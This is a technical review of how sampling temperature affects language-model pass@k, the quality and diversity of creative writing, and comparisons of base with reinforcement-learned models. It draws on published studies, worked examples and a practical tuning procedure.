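For any single problem, the temperature with the highest chance of success on one attempt also gives the highest pass@k for every k. The best temperature for a benchmark can therefore change with k only because its problems respond differently to temperature. Jeong (2026) uses this in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* to work out when the best temperature rises with k, as it did for Codex.

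Hard problems count for more in the choice of temperature as k grows, as in the made-up example of two programming problems. The best temperature rises with k if two conditions hold. First, raising the temperature from any starting point must help harder problems proportionally more than easier ones, or hurt them proportionally less. Second, for each k, pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies.

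In one of Jeong's examples, each attempt at temperature T has a 0.60 − 0.30T chance of success on half the problems and a 0.25 + 0.15T chance on the other half, with T between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten, and it approaches 0.78 as the number of attempts grows.

The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts grows. In another example, a fifth of the problems have a success chance of 0.7 − 0.6T per attempt at temperature T, and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6T. The best temperature for one attempt is 1, which suits the larger group. But at T = 1 the model solves the larger group in 80% of attempts and the smaller group in only 10%, so extra attempts help most on the smaller group, which does better at low temperatures. The best temperature drops to 0.72 for three attempts and approaches 0.42 as attempts increase further.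 The usual advice to raise the temperature for more attempts is therefore based on a pattern seen in experiments, and it can fail on a particular set of problems.

In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) look for the sampling method that maximises pass@k while keeping the output varied and plausible enough. With those two limits fixed, the solution does not depend on k. The best temperature rises with k only after they add a rule that requires more variety when there are more attempts. Their theorem therefore makes the usual advice to raise the temperature with k precise, but gives little independent support for it. The best temperature did rise with k when they tested a range of temperatures on a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, but they used only 50 HumanEval problems.

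### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

If problems have different best temperatures, a mixture of temperatures might solve more of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, made an early case for this with two problems and two settings. The first setting solves one problem in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%, and the second setting has the reverse success rates. Ten attempts per problem with either setting alone give an average pass@10 of 37.3%, while five with each give 43.8%.

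In one set of experiments, eight attempts spread evenly over many settings solved more LiveCodeBench problems than 512 attempts with the best single setting. But the settings differed in model (GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek) and programming language as well as temperature, so the result does not show how much temperature contributed.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, varied only the temperature. They gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, problems from five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning about beliefs. Each model wrote 1,024 answers per problem at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and one answer at T = 0. Which problems a model solved depended on the temperature. When a problem counted as solved if the model solved it at any temperature, the score was on average 7.3 points higher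 than with 1,024 answers at T = 0.6.

That comparison gives the mixture 12 times as many attempts, so some of the gain would appear even if every temperature were equally good. Wu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts only for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. After they used GPT-5 to reject correct answers with bad reasoning, the model solved no more problems with 13,312 attempts per problem at T = 0.7 than with 1,024. Spreading the attempts over several temperatures raised the score by 6.67 points, or two of the benchmark's 30 problems.

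One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell a temperature effect from luck. Qwen3-4B solved a problem about the zeros of a trigonometric function in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Even if its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would fail all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9 about 14% of the time. With 30 problems and 12 temperatures, some gaps like this are bound to appear by chance.

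Low temperatures were also largely redundant. Wu and colleagues needed fewer temperatures to reach the full score when they added them one by one from the highest down than from the lowest up. They dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3 from their recommended mixture.

#### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues also claim that sampling at several temperatures lets base models match models trained by reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from one pair of models on the same 30 AIME problems: Qwen3-4B and Polaris-4B-Preview, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B. However, Qwen3-4B is not a base model. It had already been through post-training, and Wu and colleagues ran it in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

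They sampled Polaris only at T = 1.4, the temperature its developers recommend, and Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B's pass@k came closer to Polaris's as k grew but did not reach it. When samples from all temperatures were pooled, Qwen3-4B left three problems unsolved. Polaris also left three unsolved, two of them the same. They used 128 samples per problem. If that means 128 at each temperature, as in the main experiment, Qwen3-4B had about 14 times as many attempts as Polaris in the pooled comparison.

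The result shows that an already trained model could match its further-trained version on a small test when it had a wider choice of temperatures and probably many more attempts. A fair test would sweep temperature for both models and give each the same number of attempts. It would also need to include a true base model to support the claim about base models.

### Tuning one temperature to k

Orly and colleagues compared mixtures with single temperatures on equal budgets. For each k, they used the measured profiles to calculate the best possible way to divide k attempts among the temperatures. If p_ij is the chance of solving problem i at temperature j, and K_j is the number of attempts at that temperature, the best division minimises the average over problems of

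(1 − p_i1)^K_1 × (1 − p_i2)^K_2 × …

which is the chance that every attempt fails. They then compared this division with an even spread over all temperatures and with every single temperature. The next table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B Instruct on 359 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Attempts | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Best single temperature | Even spread | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
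| 1 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 18.6% (T = 0.3) | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 47.5% (T = 0.8) | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 74.4% (T = 0.9) | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% (T = 1.0) | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Orly and colleagues report that the best division of attempts among temperatures beats any fixed temperature by about 10%, in relative terms, for at least some k. The advantage can be smaller, as in the full results for Mistral, where T = 0.6 stays within 7% of the best score at every k up to 512. Choosing a single temperature separately for each k closes nearly all of this gap. On LiveCodeBench, the best division beat the best single temperature for a given k by at most about half a point, across all four models and every k up to 512. The largest difference was for Qwen3-8B with two attempts.

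Spreading attempts evenly across temperatures did worse than using one tuned temperature, but not disastrously, because some attempts always fall in a useful range. The spread included temperatures up to 2.0, where Mistral solves almost nothing, so a narrower range would do better.

Wu and colleagues found the 7.3-point gain by comparing their mixture with T = 0.6 at 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, most of the models that Orly and colleagues tested did best at a temperature of about 1.0 or higher. Some of the gain probably came from a baseline temperature that was too low, and some from the larger number of attempts.

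The best temperature varied widely between benchmarks. At 256 attempts, it ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 on LiveCodeBench and MATH-500 but from 1.5 to 3.0 on Hi-ToM. Guessing probably explains the high Hi-ToM temperatures. Each question has 15 options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 67% of the time. Orly and colleagues also kept only the questions that each model got right less than 30% of the time at its best temperature, and guesses make up a larger share of the successes on those questions.

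### When two temperatures beat one

When attempts are split across several temperatures, those made at a temperature that suits one problem are mostly wasted on another. Suppose the curves of success chance against temperature for two problems have the same shape but peak at different temperatures. Each problem has a success chance of P_E (E for "expert") at its own best temperature and almost no chance at the other's. At a compromise temperature between the two peaks, both have a success chance of P_C.

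If the user splits k attempts evenly between the two best temperatures, each problem gets only k/2 useful attempts, and the model solves it with probability

1 − (1 − P_E)^(k/2)

If all k attempts use the compromise temperature, the probability is

1 − (1 − P_C)^k

Splitting is better when (1 − P_E)^(k/2) is smaller than (1 − P_C)^k. Taking the k/2-th root of both sides gives 1 − P_E < (1 − P_C)², or

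P_E > 2P_C − P_C²

For hard problems, P_C² is tiny, so the condition becomes P_E > 2P_C and doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Splitting halves the useful attempts on each problem, so it helps only if each of those attempts is about twice as likely to succeed as one would be without splitting.

With P_E = 0.02 and 100 attempts, splitting the attempts between temperatures gives a 64% chance of solving each problem. Using the compromise temperature for all 100 gives a 76% chance if P_C is 0.014, but only 55% if P_C is 0.008.

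Real profiles have tails, so an attempt at one problem's best temperature may also solve the other. The two temperatures also don't have to be exactly at the peaks. For bell-shaped profiles of equal height and width, Orly and colleagues calculate that the threshold falls from 2P_C to about 1.65P_C. Splitting attempts between two temperatures is then better slightly more often, but the peaks still have to be well apart.

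The example from Zhang and colleagues has only two settings, with no compromise between them. If a third setting solved each problem in 7% of attempts, using it for all ten attempts would give a pass@10 of 52%, compared with 43.8% from mixing. Temperature is continuous, so such a middle value is usually available. There is nothing halfway between GPT-4o and Gemini, or between Python and C++, which may be why mixing models and languages gained so much more than mixing temperatures.

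Orly and colleagues' formulas imply that failing to split attempts across temperatures can do more harm than splitting them needlessly, although the researchers also argue that needless splitting does far more harm. With P_E = 0.02 and 100 attempts, needless splitting loses at most 23 points, when P_C is as high as P_E. Using one temperature can lose up to 64 points, when P_C is close to zero. The case for a single temperature therefore depends on how often real profiles overlap.

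To measure the overlap, they defined a problem's efficient range as the temperatures at which its chance of success is at least half its peak. Among the easiest MATH-500 problems, a single temperature lay in every problem's efficient range. In the worst group of the hardest problems, the best shared temperature covered between a third and two thirds of the problems, depending on the model. Mixing temperatures can therefore help more on very hard problems, although the efficient ranges narrowed slowly, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in difficulty.

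For a whole set of problems, Jeong gives an exact test of whether some mixture of temperatures A and B beats both A alone and B alone. Take the problems that remain unsolved after k − 1 attempts at A. The last attempt must be more likely to succeed at B than at A. After k − 1 attempts at B, it must be more likely to succeed at A. In symbols, with the averages taken over problems, both of these must hold:

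average of (1 − p_A)^(k−1) × (p_B − p_A) > 0

average of (1 − p_B)^(k−1) × (p_A − p_B) > 0

If only the first holds, B alone is better than any mixture of the two.

### Which problems affect the choice

The other reason that one tuned temperature is usually enough is that, for a given k, most problems hardly affect the choice. Orly and colleagues measure a problem's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

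where P is its single-attempt success chance. H is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of solving it (exactly 1 − 1/e). A problem with P = 0.01 has a hardness of about 100. Rearranging the definition gives 1 − P = e^(−1/H), so

pass@k = 1 − e^(−k/H)

Only the ratio k/H matters, so a temperature that lowers a problem's hardness by 1% has almost the same effect as 1% more attempts. To see which problems gain most from a little more sampling, take the derivative with respect to k:

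(1/H) × e^(−k/H)

For a fixed k, this is largest when H = k, where it equals 1/(ek). Dividing by that maximum and writing α for k/H gives the relative sensitivity of a problem:

α × e^(1−α)

The table shows what this means for 100 attempts when a better temperature raises a problem's success chance by half.

| Success chance P | Hardness H | Pass@100 | Pass@100 with P half as high again | α·e^(1−α) |
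|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 63.4% | 77.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The model will almost certainly solve the easiest problem and fail the hardest at either temperature. The factor stays above 1/e for hardness between about k/3 and 6k. With 100 attempts, that range covers success chances per attempt from about 3% down to 0.16%.

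A problem's influence falls much faster as it gets easier than as it gets harder. A problem that takes about k/10 attempts on average to solve has almost no influence, while one that takes about 10k attempts still has a quarter of the maximum. On a benchmark with many very hard problems, the best temperature can therefore depend partly on problems that usually take far more than the intended k attempts to solve.

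For problems in the narrow range of difficulty that matters, temperature profiles often overlap enough for one shared temperature to work well. As k grows, this range shifts towards harder problems, and the tuned temperature can change as well.

This also suggests that the problems used for tuning need not closely match those the model will later face. Orly and colleagues tested this by comparing the temperature chosen on the full benchmark with the best one for each natural subset, such as one subject, one difficulty level or one coding platform. The full-benchmark temperature lost at least 1% in about an eighth of the 2,688 cases and 10% or more in only 15, all with four attempts or fewer. More extreme mismatches did more harm. When they chose a temperature for Mistral on LiveCodeBench after giving a few random problems nearly all the weight, that temperature came within 10% of the best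 score 70% of the time at k = 4 and 88% of the time at k = 512.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether to raise or lower the temperature. Among subsets whose difficulty and best temperature both differed from the full benchmark's, difficulty correctly predicted the direction of the temperature difference in only 807 of 1,526 cases (53%), little better than chance.

### Choosing a temperature in practice

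For someone with k attempts per problem and some problems with known answers, these results support a simple procedure:

1. Draw at least k answers to each tuning problem at about six temperatures, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the score is still rising at the top, go higher.
2. Calculate pass@k at each temperature for the k that will actually be used, with the unbiased estimator. Do not choose by pass@1.
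3. Pick the temperature with the highest score. If several are too close to separate, take one from the middle of the group.
4. Make all k attempts at that temperature. Split them between two temperatures only if the split also wins on problems that played no part in choosing it.

If tuning the temperature at a large k takes too much compute, tuning at a smaller k is a reasonable substitute, since the best temperature changed by no more than 0.2 between 256 and 1,024 attempts in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Without known answers, the options are to use an entropy-based method such as TURN, from Du and colleagues, or to spread the attempts evenly over a moderate range of temperatures.

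Truncation may be worth tuning too. On the hard Hi-ToM questions, Qwen3-0.6B at T = 2.0 with a min-p of about 0.03 had a pass@16 about 7 points higher than at the best temperature without truncation. Mistral gained nearly as much with a smaller min-p, but the gain disappeared by 1,024 attempts. These gains are much larger than those from mixing temperatures on LiveCodeBench, but they come from two small models on questions where guessing plays a large part.

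The procedure assumes a perfect checker. For a fallible one, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit on what more sampling can achieve when the user submits one of the accepted answers at random. Suppose a single attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. As attempts increase, the chance of submitting a correct answer approaches

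tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This limit depends on p itself, so a temperature that makes most individual answers worse now does harm that more attempts don't remove. Take the earlier made-up pair of problems, with success chances of 90% and 0.1% at T = 0.2, and 60% and 2% at T = 0.8. With a perfect checker and 100 attempts, the average success rate is 93% at the higher temperature and 55% at the lower. With a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the rates are 63% and 51%, a much smaller gap. A user with a fallible checker should therefore choose the temperature based on the share of submitted answers that are correct.

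Iyengar found that a small labelled pilot was enough to plan this kind of sampling. The method typically used 8 to 64 answers per problem and came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The plans varied the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking, but not the temperature.

The evidence for a single tuned temperature also comes from small models writing fairly short answers. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning and limited answers to between 500 and 4,096 tokens. The best temperature could vary with k in a different way for a large model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

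Their analysis also excludes any problem whose success chance stays below 0.1% at every temperature. At 1,024 attempts, though, a problem that the model solves once in 2,000 tries still has more than 80% of the maximum influence on the choice of temperature. The results for the largest k therefore omit some of the problems that matter most there, and they cannot show whether a mixture of temperatures would find such rare solutions.

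## Rating creative writing at different temperatures

A story has no correct answer, so people or another model must rate its quality. These ratings are noisy, and a temperature that improves one aspect of a story can harm another. The studies of temperature that used human raters are small, and they suggest that a higher temperature makes stories slightly more novel but somewhat less coherent. They measure the average draft, but temperature could matter more to a writer who generates many drafts and keeps the best.

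Variety is separate from quality, since a set of drafts can all be good and still tell the same story. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found this kind of repetition in a word-listing task meant to test divergent thinking. Across six models at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families, Llama, Phi and Qwen. A judge who saw only one list would have no reason to object to these words.

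### Designing a sweep with raters

A temperature sweep on creative writing follows the same plan as one on exam questions, with two extra precautions in the rating. Raters should not know which temperature produced a text, and each should read the texts in a different random order, because people's standards can drift as they read.

Novelty and coherence need separate scores. Suppose a higher temperature raises average novelty from 5 to 7 out of 10 and lowers coherence from 8 to 6. Averaging the two scores gives 6.5 at both temperatures, which hides both changes.

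A sweep also needs many stories and several prompts. If a model happens to write an unusually good story at T = 1, 50 raters may agree that it is good, but their ratings provide no evidence about the next story at T = 1. Several prompts are needed because disorder harms some kinds of story less than others. Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) point out in *CS4* that a logical flaw may be acceptable in an adventure story but disastrous in a detective story.

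Longer texts can receive better ratings just because they are longer. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to compare creative texts that a small chat model generated under many settings with texts it generated at T = 1. Greedy texts won 46.6% of their comparisons but were 7% shorter on average. Correcting for length raised their win rate to 49.9%, which almost eliminated the apparent disadvantage of greedy decoding.

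Finally, the evaluator needs a score for each set of drafts. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, calculate one from the probabilities that a base model assigns to the text:

D = C × a_n

Here a_n is the average surprise of the last of n drafts, in bits per byte, after the base model has processed the others. It is low if the earlier drafts make the last one predictable. C is a coherence term equal to 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise of each draft on its own. If h is 1 bit per byte, C is 0.5. Random characters are surprising however many drafts come before them, so C is meant to stop them from scoring well.

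The formula only partly prevents incoherent text from scoring well. With Qwen2.5-3B, random noise scored 0.05, a set of drafts on one theme scored 0.09, and a set with several coherent themes scored 0.19, but a set with several themes and scrambled text scored 0.29. A single score for a set can therefore reward incoherence even when it is designed not to. It is safer to report variety and coherence separately, and to have people rate the coherence.

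### Novelty and coherence in 31 stories

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the common description of temperature as a creativity parameter. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, a preference-tuned model, the prompt "Write a story." They started the model's reply with "Here it is:" so that the story would begin immediately. At each step, they sampled from only the 50 most probable tokens, a rule called top-k that keeps the same candidate tokens at every temperature.

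The seven temperatures ran from 0.001 to 2 in steps of about a third. Peeperkorn and colleagues took five different stories of at least 300 tokens at each temperature except the lowest, where the model produced only one story besides the greedy one. This made 31 stories. Each of 36 non-expert raters scored five of them on five-point scales. The raters knew that a language model had written the stories, but not that the temperature varied.

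Raters compared each story with the greedy one for novelty and typicality. They also scored each story by itself for cohesion (whether its sentences, characters and events fit together) and coherence (whether a reader can easily follow it). A coherence score of 5 means very difficult to follow, so a positive slope means stories become less coherent as the temperature rises.

| Quality | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error | Agreement between raters (Cronbach's α) |
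|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.308 | 0.138 | 0.55 |
| Typicality | −0.095 | 0.118 | 0.66 |
| Cohesion | −0.181 | 0.112 | 0.60 |
| Coherence (higher is worse) | +0.240 | 0.122 | 0.75 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 therefore adds about 0.6 points of novelty and makes stories about 0.5 points harder to follow. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.17 points on both scales, so these changes are each about half a standard deviation. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that temperature affects creativity much less than the name "creativity parameter" suggests.

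Even these two effects are uncertain. The slopes are 2.2 and 2.0 times their standard errors, which is just enough for significance in a single test. The study tested four qualities, and neither slope would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Agreement between raters was also below the usual minimum of 0.7 for every quality except coherence. If all ratings were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in novelty between two temperatures would require about 240 ratings at each. This study had about 30 ratings at most of its temperatures.

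The results are reasonable evidence against a large average effect of temperature for this model, prompt and truncation rule. They don't identify a best temperature, because a linear fit has no peak. Novelty here means difference from one greedily decoded story, so a draft can count as novel without being original by a reader's wider standards.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far they were from the greedy story. The wording differed a lot at temperatures between 0.3 and 1, and did not clearly differ more above 1. The stories at different temperatures overlapped heavily in meaning. A higher temperature mainly made a small sample more likely to contain an unusual story, which is useful to someone who will read only a few drafts.

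### The dispute over min-p at high temperatures

Other human ratings come from a dispute about min-p, the rule that discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one. Nguyen and colleagues claim min-p keeps creative writing coherent at high temperatures, and the machine-learning conference ICLR selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

In the first human study, Llama 3 70B answered the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Of the raters recruited online, 54 passed the attention checks. For each setting, raters read three short samples and scored them together from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, meaning how much the samples differed. The table gives quality first and diversity second, for the looser of two truncation strengths.

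| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p gave better quality and more diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original paper had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which made up a third of all those collected. It had also based its claim of a significant advantage over top-p on one test that pooled every setting. These included top-p at 0.1, which is so strict that the three samples were nearly alike and got diversity scores of about 2.

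Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with each alternative separately, for both scores at each temperature in the table. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After correcting for the 12 tests, they found it significantly better only in quality against untruncated sampling at T = 3. In their reading of the raters' written comments, more people preferred untruncated sampling than min-p.

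Another reason for caution is that samples generated with the same settings got different scores. Raters scored untruncated sampling twice at each temperature, once alongside each truncation strength. At T = 1, the two sets of samples got 7.55 and 7.96 for quality and 7.08 and 7.66 for diversity. Most of the differences between columns in the table are no larger than these gaps. Every rater also read the same three samples for a given setting, so more raters could not have shown whether another three would score similarly.

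Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to their table and running a second study. The software in the first study had applied temperature after truncation, which they say blurred the differences between samplers, so they switched to software that applies it before. They also told raters to penalise incoherence, because raters in the first study had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage of broken English at T = 3. Each setting now had one complete story instead of three short samples. These are the quality scores, with two for untruncated sampling because raters again scored it twice:

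| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43, 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03, 1.30 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03, 1.00 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

The second study supports a narrower claim, that min-p can keep a story readable at temperatures where other settings fail. At T = 3, only min-p at 0.1 scored well above the minimum. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's clear advantages appear in conditions where its own scores are lower. With min-p at 0.1, quality was about the same at T = 1 and T = 2 but fell at T = 3, so these ratings give no reason to choose a very high temperature to improve average quality.

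The study also reports diversity scores, but raters who see one story per setting cannot judge how much drafts differ. The two sides also disagree about the diversity score for min-p at 0.05 and T = 2, which the paper reports as 7.80 and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate as 5.80 from the published data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study, while 5.80 would be lower than every diversity score at T = 1.

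The two studies also conflict on untruncated sampling at T = 2, which scored about 7.8 in the first and about 1 in the second. The order of temperature and truncation cannot explain this, because untruncated sampling has no truncation step. More lenient raters may account for part of the gap. The software in the first study may also have been truncating without the researchers' knowledge, since even the broken passage from T = 3 consisted mostly of ordinary English words.

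Ratings by a model are also inconclusive. In GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, the best of nearly 40 settings was min-p at 0.1 with T = 1.5, which won 56.5% of the time against ordinary sampling at T = 1. When the comparison was repeated with a different random seed, that setting won 52.9% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it was not clearly better than an even split. The first figure is probably too high because it was selected as the best of many results, like the peak of a temperature sweep.

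In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) wrote that Nguyen and colleagues had made some corrections but kept their central claims. Schaeffer also criticised a 2026 human evaluation of p-less sampling, a newer method. The evaluation compared p-less sampling at T = 2 with default sampling at T = 1, so any difference in the results could come from the method, the temperature or both.

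The dispute also bears on whether sampling can make a model's answers more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studies how similar models' answers are, found that 81% of answer pairs remained highly similar under min-p and concluded that preserving diversity requires changes in training. Schaeffer objects that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure does not rule out other sampling methods.

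### Base models and preference-tuned models

A less varied model can still produce more distinct ideas that are good enough to use. Suppose a base model writes 100 drafts that all differ, but only 10 are good enough to use. A preference-tuned model also writes 100 drafts, and 80 are good enough, but those 80 contain only 20 distinct ideas. The tuned model still produces twice as many usable ideas as the base model, even though its drafts are far less diverse.

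In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of model outputs with and without a quality threshold. When they ignored quality, preference-tuned models often produced less diverse outputs, particularly after reinforcement learning. When they counted only outputs that met the threshold, a measure they call effective semantic diversity, the same models were more diverse than base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Their tasks were open-ended but needed no human judges, so the result may not apply to stories whose quality depends on a reader's taste.

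*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions can be right, because the result depends on how good a draft must be to count. A judge who values originality more than polish might accept every draft in the example above, which would give the base model 100 usable ideas.

Atmakuru and colleagues tested the limits of preference tuning by asking models for increasingly specific stories. They gave versions of OLMo-7B a story by GPT-4 and between 7 and 39 requirements, and asked for a revision that met them all. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged the stories' coherence and counted the requirements they satisfied. The preference-tuned version did better than the version with only supervised fine-tuning, but by much less when there were many requirements. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference tuning helps a model select good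 stories resembling its training data, but does little for stories unlike anything in it. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, since following 39 instructions is difficult for other reasons too.

Khoriaty and colleagues applied their set score to four stages of OLMo-2-7B, sampling ten answers of up to 100 tokens for each of 300 prompts. The score fell at each step from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to RLVR. The score includes no human rating of quality, so this result is compatible with Shypula and colleagues' finding that tuned models produce more variety among good outputs.

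Each OLMo experiment used the same temperature for all versions, 0.8 for the constrained stories and 1.0 for the set score. The tuned versions might do best at a higher temperature, as Codex-S did. A fairer comparison would test each version at several temperatures and report how much variety there is among the outputs that meet the same quality bar.

Verbalized sampling is an alternative that changes the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method: the user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, and then draws one according to those probabilities. The idea is that preference tuning favours typical text because human annotators do, and that asking for a distribution brings out less typical answers. The model generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer. The reply is still sampled at some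 temperature, so the two methods can be combined. An evaluator would need to run the same temperature sweep with and without the prompt to measure how much the prompt adds.

### The best of k drafts

The creative counterpart of pass@k is the expected rating of the best of k drafts:

best-of-k = E[max(R_1, …, R_k)]

where R_i is the rating of the i-th draft and E is the average over repeated draws. If ratings can only be 0 or 1, this is exactly pass@k. An evaluator with n rated drafts, sorted from the lowest rating r_1 to the highest r_n, can estimate it without bias as

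best-of-k ≈ Σ r_i × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(i − 1, k − 1) is the number of groups of k drafts in which draft i ranks highest. With ratings of 4, 6 and 9 and k = 2, the three possible pairs have maxima of 6, 9 and 9, so the estimate is 8. The average single draft scores 6.3.

A temperature that lowers the average rating can raise the best-of-k rating if it also spreads the ratings out. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at T = 0.7, and a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 at T = 1.2. The expected best of k drafts is then:

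| Drafts | T = 0.7 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 7.01 | 7.03 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 7.54 |

The lower temperature is better for one or two drafts and the higher one for ten. The best temperature can change in this way for a single prompt because a rating has many levels. With pass@k, where each answer either passes or fails, the best temperature can change with k only across a set of problems. If the writer needs a draft that scores at least 6, the chance per draft is 84% at T = 0.7 and 50% at T = 1.2, so the lower temperature is better for any number of drafts. If the draft must score at least 8, the chances are 0.1% and 2.3%, so the higher temperature is better.

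Someone still has to pick the best draft. If that person's ratings in the example have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the draft they choose from ten has an average true quality of about 6.7 at either temperature, so the advantage of T = 1.2 disappears. Their ratings of the chosen drafts would average more than 9, because the highest rating tends to go to a draft they overrated.

Neither Peeperkorn and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report best-of-k ratings. In the first min-p study, raters gave one quality score to three samples together, and in the second they saw only one story per setting. Peeperkorn and colleagues did publish ratings of individual stories, but only five per temperature. That gives a single best-of-five result for each temperature, which is too little for a useful estimate. Measuring best-of-k quality properly would require many drafts per prompt at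 each temperature, with one group of raters choosing the best drafts and another scoring them, so that errors in choosing do not inflate the scores.

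## Comparing a base model with its reinforcement-learned version

In many experiments, RLVR raises a model's pass@1, but the starting model solves more problems than the trained one when both get tens or hundreds of attempts. On mathematics problems, the trained model is often behind by a few percentage points, and some trained models are not behind. The gap is much larger on some agent tasks, though most of the models in those tests went through several kinds of post-training.

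### How two curves cross

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are of type A and half of type B. The base model solves type A in 30% of attempts and type B in 2%. After training, the figures are 90% and 0.1%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.3% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61.3% |

The curves cross between six and seven attempts. The trained model has solved 99% of the type A problems by its second attempt, so further attempts help it mainly on type B, where each attempt is 20 times less likely to succeed than the base model's. It still solves 23% of type B problems within 256 attempts, but it would need about 5,200 attempts to match the base model's 99.7%.

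The curves in this example cross only because training lowered the success chance on type B. If training had raised or preserved the success chance on every problem, the trained model would do at least as well as the base model at every k. A crossing between the true curves therefore proves that training made some problems harder for the model, but not that any became impossible. A crossing between measured curves can also be luck.

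### What Yue and colleagues compared

Yue and colleagues tested trained models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Only the mathematics tests in this table started from true base models.

| Domain | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base models: Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M (instruction-tuned) | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
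| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (distilled) | LiveCodeBench |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (instruction-tuned) | MathVista, MathVision |

They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and gave the two models in each comparison the same prompt, without worked examples. The token budget was 16,384 in most tests. They typically drew 128, 256 or 1,024 samples per problem, using the largest number for small competition sets such as AIME24.

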